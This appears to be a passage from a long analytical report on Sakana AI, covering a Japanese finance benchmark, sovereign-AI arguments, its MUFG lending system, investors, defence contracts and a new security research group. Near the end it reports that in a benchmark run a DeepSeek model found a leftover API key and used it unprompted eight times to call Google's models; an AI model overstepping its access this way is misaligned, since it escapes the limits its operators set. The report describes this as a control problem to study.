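| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 58.2 | 75.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open | 57.7 | 87.6 |
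| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open | 50.9 | 75.8 |

The three closed models are American. Mistral Large 4 is French, and the other eight open-weight models are Chinese.

Answering from memory, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished about ten points behind GPT-6 Astra, even though Moonshot reports that Kimi beats Astra on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding and other computer tasks. The gap was largest on the exam that relied most on Japanese statutes, the tax accountant exam, where Astra scored 73.7 and Kimi scored 48.1. They were only 0.1 points apart on the Level 1 Nissho bookkeeping exam, which is mostly calculation.

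Sugiura and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, classify the failed answers, and missing knowledge was the most common cause overall. In a typical failure, a model knew the purpose of a legal provision but couldn't list its requirements. One of the researchers classified 30 failures by hand and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 26.

Every model improved when it could look things up. The models used e-Gov, the Japanese government's database of statutes, most often. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.9, almost as high as Astra's score from memory, and the gap between the best closed and best open-weight model shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. The ranking stayed much the same, probably because choosing which statute to look for requires some knowledge of the law.

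The results raise doubts about Namazu's knowledge of Japanese finance. Kimi K2.6, the base of the version Sakana sells to other companies, scored 59.1 from memory and came last of the 12 models with tools. Namazu itself was not tested, and Sakana's additional training may have helped it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 24 points more than K2.6 from memory, so Sakana could probably improve Namazu's knowledge more by switching to the newer base than by tuning the old one further. However, the newer model has 2.8 trillion parameters and would be expensive to run.

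High exam scores also don't guarantee that a model can do useful work. EDINET-Bench, an earlier Sakana benchmark, tested models on detecting fraud and forecasting earnings, using ten years of Japanese companies' annual reports. Even the leading models at the time did only slightly better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Knowing more about Japanese rules may not be enough for tasks like these.

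### Does Japan need its own language models?

JFinBench shows that many models lack knowledge of Japan, but it doesn't show that Japan needs to build its own. The highest scores came from American models, whose developers evidently taught them a lot of Japanese tax law. The test included no Japanese model, so the results don't show whether one would have beaten Kimi, let alone Astra.

The results are more useful for estimating what Japan would lose if American companies cut off its access to their models. Japanese users could still download an open-weight model and connect it to the statutes. On these exams, the best such combination scored 4.4 points lower than the best American one. That loss is tolerable for many purposes, but it would be larger for a ministry that rules out Chinese models. With tools, Mistral Large 4, the only non-Chinese open-weight model tested, trailed Astra by 22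 points.

A better argument for Japanese developers is that they will work on things foreign companies neglect. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that open-weight models have nearly caught up in areas their makers prioritise, such as coding, but not in specialised ones such as Japanese finance. Sakana has a commercial reason to care about the tax accountant exam, and more reason than Moonshot to hire someone like Tarin Clanuwat. According to Giseburt in *Sharing Traditional Edo Culture Through AI*, Clanuwat has a doctorate in classical Japanese literature and works at Sakana on AI that understands Japanese culture and society.

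But a developer can act on those priorities without pre-training a model from scratch. The Swallow project (2026), a Japanese academic effort, took Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued training it, much as Sakana did with Nemotron. The project reports an average of 0.557 on Japanese tasks, ahead of comparable open models. Foreign companies can also adapt models this way. Nvidia adapted one of its own small models to Japanese, using public sources such as Wikipedia and a library of Japanese literature, and promoted it as a model for "Japanese Sovereign AI".

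Some Japanese companies have trained models from scratch. CodeNote's blog survey, *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, reports that Stockmark's 100-billion-parameter model scored 90% on business questions, against 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that a 22-billion-parameter model from CyberAgent matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The CyberAgent result is more interesting because it suggests that a model built for Japanese can make up for its smaller size. However, GPT-4o and Llama 3 both date from 2024, and the best American models have improved a lot since.

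A fairer test would give Stockmark's model, Namazu and eventually Sawara the same exams as GPT-6 Astra. Sugiura and colleagues have published their code, and one person checked all six 2026 exams in about 12 hours, so a university or ministry could repeat the test every year.

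## Work with MUFG, ministries and the defence sector

In June 2026, Romero told his listeners that Japanese companies are further ahead with AI than most people realise, a point he credited to Ha. He meant systems that employees use every day, rather than trials and press releases. His episode notes also list the problem of designing AI workflows so that users don't hand over their decisions. That problem matters a great deal in banking and defence, two of the main fields in which Sakana works with clients.

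The claim about adoption is hard to test, partly because "use" can mean that a company has bought an AI tool, that a few employees are trying it out, or that most of them depend on it. At MUFG, the financial group that owns Japan's largest bank, all staff have AI tools but only half use them regularly, according to Computer Weekly. That is still a lot of people in a group with about 140,000 employees, so the claim holds for at least one large company. But MUFG is an unusually keen adopter, and Ha sees Japanese business mainly through customers who have already decided to buy AI. A national survey would be a better test if it measured regular use and not just access.

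### MUFG as investor and customer

Ha told Romero that Sakana had "absolutely no plan for monetization" in its first year. MUFG invested soon after that year ended and announced in September 2024 that it had become Sakana's largest Japanese corporate investor (MUFG, 2024).

MUFG knew it was taking a risk. Morito Emi, head of its digital strategy division, explained in MUFG Innovation Partners' *MUFG Startup Summit Report* (2025) that managers normally have to state the expected return before they get a budget, which is difficult with AI projects. MUFG therefore gave its most important long-term AI work special treatment and cut other budgets to pay for it.

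Ryosuke Okuta, a project manager at Sakana, described the technical risks at the same event. Language models invent information, and over a long chain of reasoning a model can start to treat a possibility as a fact. To address this, Sakana had one AI agent check another's answer. Okuta pointed out that a fourth human checker might not take the job seriously, whereas an AI would. This is an advantage, but extra checkers help only if they make different mistakes. If two agents rely on the same out-of-date rule, the second will approve the first one's error. Okuta thought the hardest part was digitising paper records such as handwritten notes of phone calls.

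Sakana set up a business development division in March 2025 and two months later signed a partnership with MUFG, which the bank said would last more than three years (MUFG, 2025). The Japan Times valued the deal at ¥5 billion ($34 million), more than Sakana's seed round. The first job was to automate the writing of documents that require expert knowledge, such as credit approval memos, using Sakana's experience with the AI Scientist. Writing a credit memo, like writing a research paper, involves gathering evidence and arguing for a conclusion.

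Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, also became MUFG's AI adviser. He advises the bank on AI strategy, keeps its managers informed and introduces them to people in the field. Sakana AI presented the role as a way to keep everyone aligned with the bank's plans, and it probably does help to get an ambitious project through a large organisation. But MUFG owns part of Sakana AI and gains if the company does well, and Ito has an obvious reason to favour its products. The deal is therefore weaker evidence of Sakana AI's quality than a similar contract from a bank with no shares in the company would be.

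### What the lending system does

Sakana's system writes the first draft of the proposals that bank staff must prepare for loans. For example, if a parts maker in Aichi wanted to borrow ¥300 million for new machines, the proposal would have to describe the business, explain how it would repay the loan and show that the loan complied with the bank's rules.

MUFG and Sakana tested the system for six months on lending to Japanese companies. Japan FinTech Observer reported in March 2026 that it drew on past loan data, internal regulations and operating manuals, and that bank officers reviewed and finalised its drafts. About 100 people took part, including relationship managers, credit officers and Sakana engineers, and a core group of 30 led the development. MUFG planned to introduce the system in phases after the trial.

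The officer still decides whether the argument holds up, what to change and whether to recommend the loan, but the draft influences those decisions. If the system leaves out that the parts maker's biggest customer is about to close a factory, the proposal may still look complete, and the officer may never think to ask. Drafts based on past loan data can also repeat the bank's old habits. If it has usually lent to companies that could pledge land as security, the drafts may undersell young companies that have no land.

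The developers want the system to learn from bankers' feedback, according to Computer Weekly. This works well if officers correct the drafts carefully, but if a tired officer accepts a weak draft, the system may learn that it was good. Keeping people in charge of decisions therefore also protects the quality of later drafts. To avoid accepting weak drafts, officers could note their own view of the borrower before reading them, although this would use some of the time the system saves.

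The planned rollout is a good sign, but MUFG had already committed to a partnership of more than three years. Better evidence would be the time saved per proposal, the share of drafts that officers had to rewrite and, some years later, how many of the loans went bad.

The size of the team also shows how much work such a system takes. Sakana AI has written of a large gap between general models and the unwritten knowledge that professionals rely on. To close it, the company assigns engineers to one field, where they redesign the work with the client. Sakana is also developing custom AI for finance with Daiwa Securities Group, a large Japanese brokerage. Building systems this way is slow because each client needs its own team, but it gives Sakana some protection from OpenAI and Google, whose models don't have access to MUFG's internal manuals.

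### Foreign money in a sovereign AI company

MUFG invested again in November 2025, in Sakana AI's Series B round. *Sakana AI Secures $135M Series B Funding* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) reported the round as first announced, at $135 million. Sakana updated its announcement in April 2026 and now gives a total of ¥32 billion ($200 million) from 20 named investors, at a valuation of ¥432 billion ($2.7 billion).

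| Country | Investors |
|---|---|
| United States (12) | Citi, Datadog, Factorial Funds, Fundomo, Geodesic Capital, Google, In-Q-Tel, Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital, NEA, Ora Global, Salesforce Ventures |
| Japan (6) | CCI Group, JAFCO, Mitsubishi Electric, MPower Partners, MUFG, STNet (part of Shikoku Electric Power's group) |
| Australia (1) | Macquarie Capital |
| Spain (1) | Santander, through its venture fund Mouro Capital |

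The list shows how many investors come from each country, but not how much each one owns. MUFG expected the deal to make it Sakana's largest Japanese investor. A notable American investor is In-Q-Tel, which Sakana calls a strategic investment body of the US government. In-Q-Tel looks for technology that American intelligence agencies can use.

Most foreign shareholders threaten sovereignty less than foreign suppliers do. Google is a shareholder in Sakana AI and also supplies it with models, including Gemini, which Sakana builds products on under a partnership between the two companies. If Washington ordered Google to stop serving Japan, Sakana would lose Gemini whether or not Google owned any shares. But Google couldn't simply take back its investment, so Sakana could keep using the money to pay its researchers.

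Shareholders matter more over the long run. They can press for a sale, push the company towards foreign customers or refuse to join the next funding round. The most delicate case is In-Q-Tel, an investor tied to the American government, whose money Sakana took six months after Ha's "bargaining chip" warning. A small stake probably gives In-Q-Tel little control, and it may even be useful in Tokyo, since Japanese and American forces need systems that work together. Still, a defence ministry that buys from Sakana partly to depend less on the United States would want to know what In-Q-Tel can see. Sakana could address much of this concern by publishing the size and voting rights of foreign stakes, and the rules that keep investors away from defence information.

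### Public computing power

Sakana has had support from the Japanese state since 2024, when it received a supercomputer grant. Through GENIAC, the economy ministry and NEDO, a government research funding agency, give domestic AI companies access to supercomputers, according to Contrary Research. GENIAC supported the research behind Namazu Small. In June 2025 the internal affairs ministry chose Sakana to develop and test technology to counter false information online.

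This help fits Ha's idea of sovereignty. A country that wants its own AI developers has to get them computing power, and lending them a supercomputer is one of the more direct ways. Without such a programme, a similar company would have to raise more money or train smaller models.

### From a competition to Sakana Defense

Sakana AI entered the defence sector through the US-Japan Global Innovation Challenge of March 2025, a contest that brought together the US Defense Department's innovation unit and the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), the procurement arm of Japan's defence ministry. Competitors had a month to propose ways to detect biological threats or counter disinformation. Sakana AI was the only one of the 60 companies to reach the final in both categories. It won neither category but received the remaining prize, the Innovative Spirit Award.

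One of its proposals combined several models, including a simulation of how people move around Tokyo, to predict how an infection would spread. The other was for a system that detected AI-generated images and explained its verdicts. Ha told TV Tokyo that Japan's defence industry was likely to use AI at every level of its technology and that this would create opportunities over the long term.

Sakana has since worked on disinformation with the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. Its system analysed more than 1.1 million social media posts, identified the narratives in them and proposed hypotheses for human analysts to check. According to Sakana AI, the newspaper verified one hypothesis, about the timeline of a coordinated campaign, through interviews with officials and experts. That is a good result for one hypothesis, but it doesn't show how many of the others were wrong.

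Sakana went on to win a paid research contract from an ATLA institute in March 2026, Australian Defence Magazine reported. The system it is developing would combine images, sound and other data from land, sea and air to help commanders decide faster where to send their resources. The contract also covers a small image-interpretation model that can run on drones and portable terminals. This model fits Ha's ideas about constraints better than most of Sakana's projects do, because a drone can carry only so much computing hardware and may lose its connection to a data centre.

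In August the defence ministry hired Sakana for an intelligence analysis pilot, according to SamSearch's *Japan Defense Ministry Awards Sakana AI Contract for Intelligence Analysis Pilot* (2026). Sakana describes the job as studying and demonstrating the AI functions that analysts need to combine information from every kind of source.

Sakana may take on a larger role in defence. Adnkronos' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026) named its technology as a candidate for the command and control system of the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military. The same report compared Japan with the United States, whose military has adopted AI faster and uses the Maven system from the American company Palantir. Maven has reportedly cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from several hours to a few minutes.

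On 27 November 2026 Sakana set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, with Ito as chairman and chief executive and Motoki Sato, who leads Sakana's defence business, as chief operating officer. Sakana wrote in its announcement that defence and intelligence would become one of its core businesses and that the work required strict protection of classified information. It also argued that the SDF has too few people for its growing range of missions and that Japan should develop, own and operate more of its critical defence technology.

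A separate company makes it easier to restrict who handles secrets. It does less about foreign ownership, since Sakana's shareholders still own the parent.

### What Sakana refuses to build

Sakana AI's defence policy excludes the use of its products for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the same two uses that Anthropic wanted to keep out of its contracts with the US Defense Department in early 2026. Sakana AI defines fully autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The company promises to prevent its products from using lethal force autonomously through technical design and contract terms, and the policy also covers its subsidiaries and future acquisitions.

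Beyond that, Sakana trusts Japanese law and sees no need to "reinvent the wheel". Article 9 of the constitution renounces war. Under the principle of *senshu bōei*, or exclusively defence-oriented policy, Japan may use only the minimum force necessary to defend itself. Separate rules govern exports of defence equipment, including where it may go and what buyers may use it for. As a practical example, Sakana cites a 2015 law that allowed the SDF to protect the weapons and equipment of American and other allied forces. The SDF has carried out this mission every year since 2017 and has never harmed anyone with its weapons while doing so.

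There is also a good democratic argument for relying on the law, since Japanese voters can remove legislators who pass a bad defence law but not Sakana's board. And if Sakana reserved a broad right to refuse lawful missions, the SDF would again depend on a supplier, now in Tokyo instead of California, that could turn off its models, which is the danger Ha described to AFP.

Sakana's policy depends on laws that can change. The power to protect allied weapons, which Sakana uses as an example, did not exist before 2015. If parliament gives the SDF wider powers, the policy will permit more too, except for the two uses it excludes. The safety record since 2017 is reassuring, but guarding an ally's ships in peacetime is only a mild test of how well the rules would work in a war.

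Much therefore depends on the two exclusions, which are fairly narrow. If an AI system proposes a target and an officer has ten seconds to approve it, the system would not be fully autonomous under Sakana's definition, because a person is still involved, even if the officer approves nearly everything. The MUFG loan officer faces a similar problem, with far more time and much less at stake. Sakana doesn't define mass domestic surveillance. Its work on disinformation involves reading social media posts in bulk, so it would help to know how the company distinguishes tracking a foreign campaign from monitoring Japanese citizens.

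A company can also change its policy faster than a parliament can change a law. Contract terms offer firmer protection because Sakana would need the customer's agreement to change them, but a customer that wanted looser terms would presumably agree. Limits built into the software would be harder to get around, though Sakana could remove them if someone paid it to.

### The Security Research Group

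Sakana AI launched a cybersecurity research group a week before it founded Sakana Defense. Ha and Akihiro Umegai, the company's chief of security research, lead the group. Sakana AI (2026) describes it as separate from the company's commercial business, with a mission to serve the public interest. The group plans to publish its research, tests and guidelines, but to withhold material that attackers could use.

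Ha's stated reason is that AI is already changing what both attackers and defenders can do, and "defenders need tools that improve as fast as the threats do". He considers security a natural subject for Sakana because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and the company has long studied evolution and groups of cooperating AI agents. He also says that a company with roots in Japan should help protect the society it builds for.

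The workload for defenders is growing. JVN iPedia, a Japanese-language database of software flaws, registered 20,073 entries in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10,869 a year earlier. Sakana does not attribute the whole increase to AI, since administrative changes also played a part. About 99% of the new entries came from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, so Japan depends on the United States even for much of its list of what to fix. The US agency that runs that database has stopped routinely analysing its older records because it has too many to handle.

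The group wants to prevent flaws during design, so that overstretched staff have fewer to fix later. It also hopes to link defensive AI agents across organisations. If one bank's agent spotted a new kind of attack, agents at other banks could prepare for it within minutes. But a false alarm could spread just as quickly, and Sakana acknowledges that nobody has settled who would be responsible when agents act on shared information.

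Such agents would also need privileged access to the systems they protect, so the group plans to study how to control them. Sakana encountered this problem in an early run of JFinBench. Researchers had left a password-like key for other AI services in the test environment, and a DeepSeek model found it and, without being told to, used it eight times to have Google's models read images.

Ha now leads both the company that sells Fugu-Cyber, a version of Fugu for security work, and the group that may have to evaluate it. Sakana promises that the group will test the company's products under the same conditions as anyone else's and publish details such as compute budgets where needed. Fugu-Cyber would be a good product to start with, because Sakana reported scores of 86.9% and 72.1% on two security tests when it released the system but gave no baseline scores and did not explain how it ran the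 tests.
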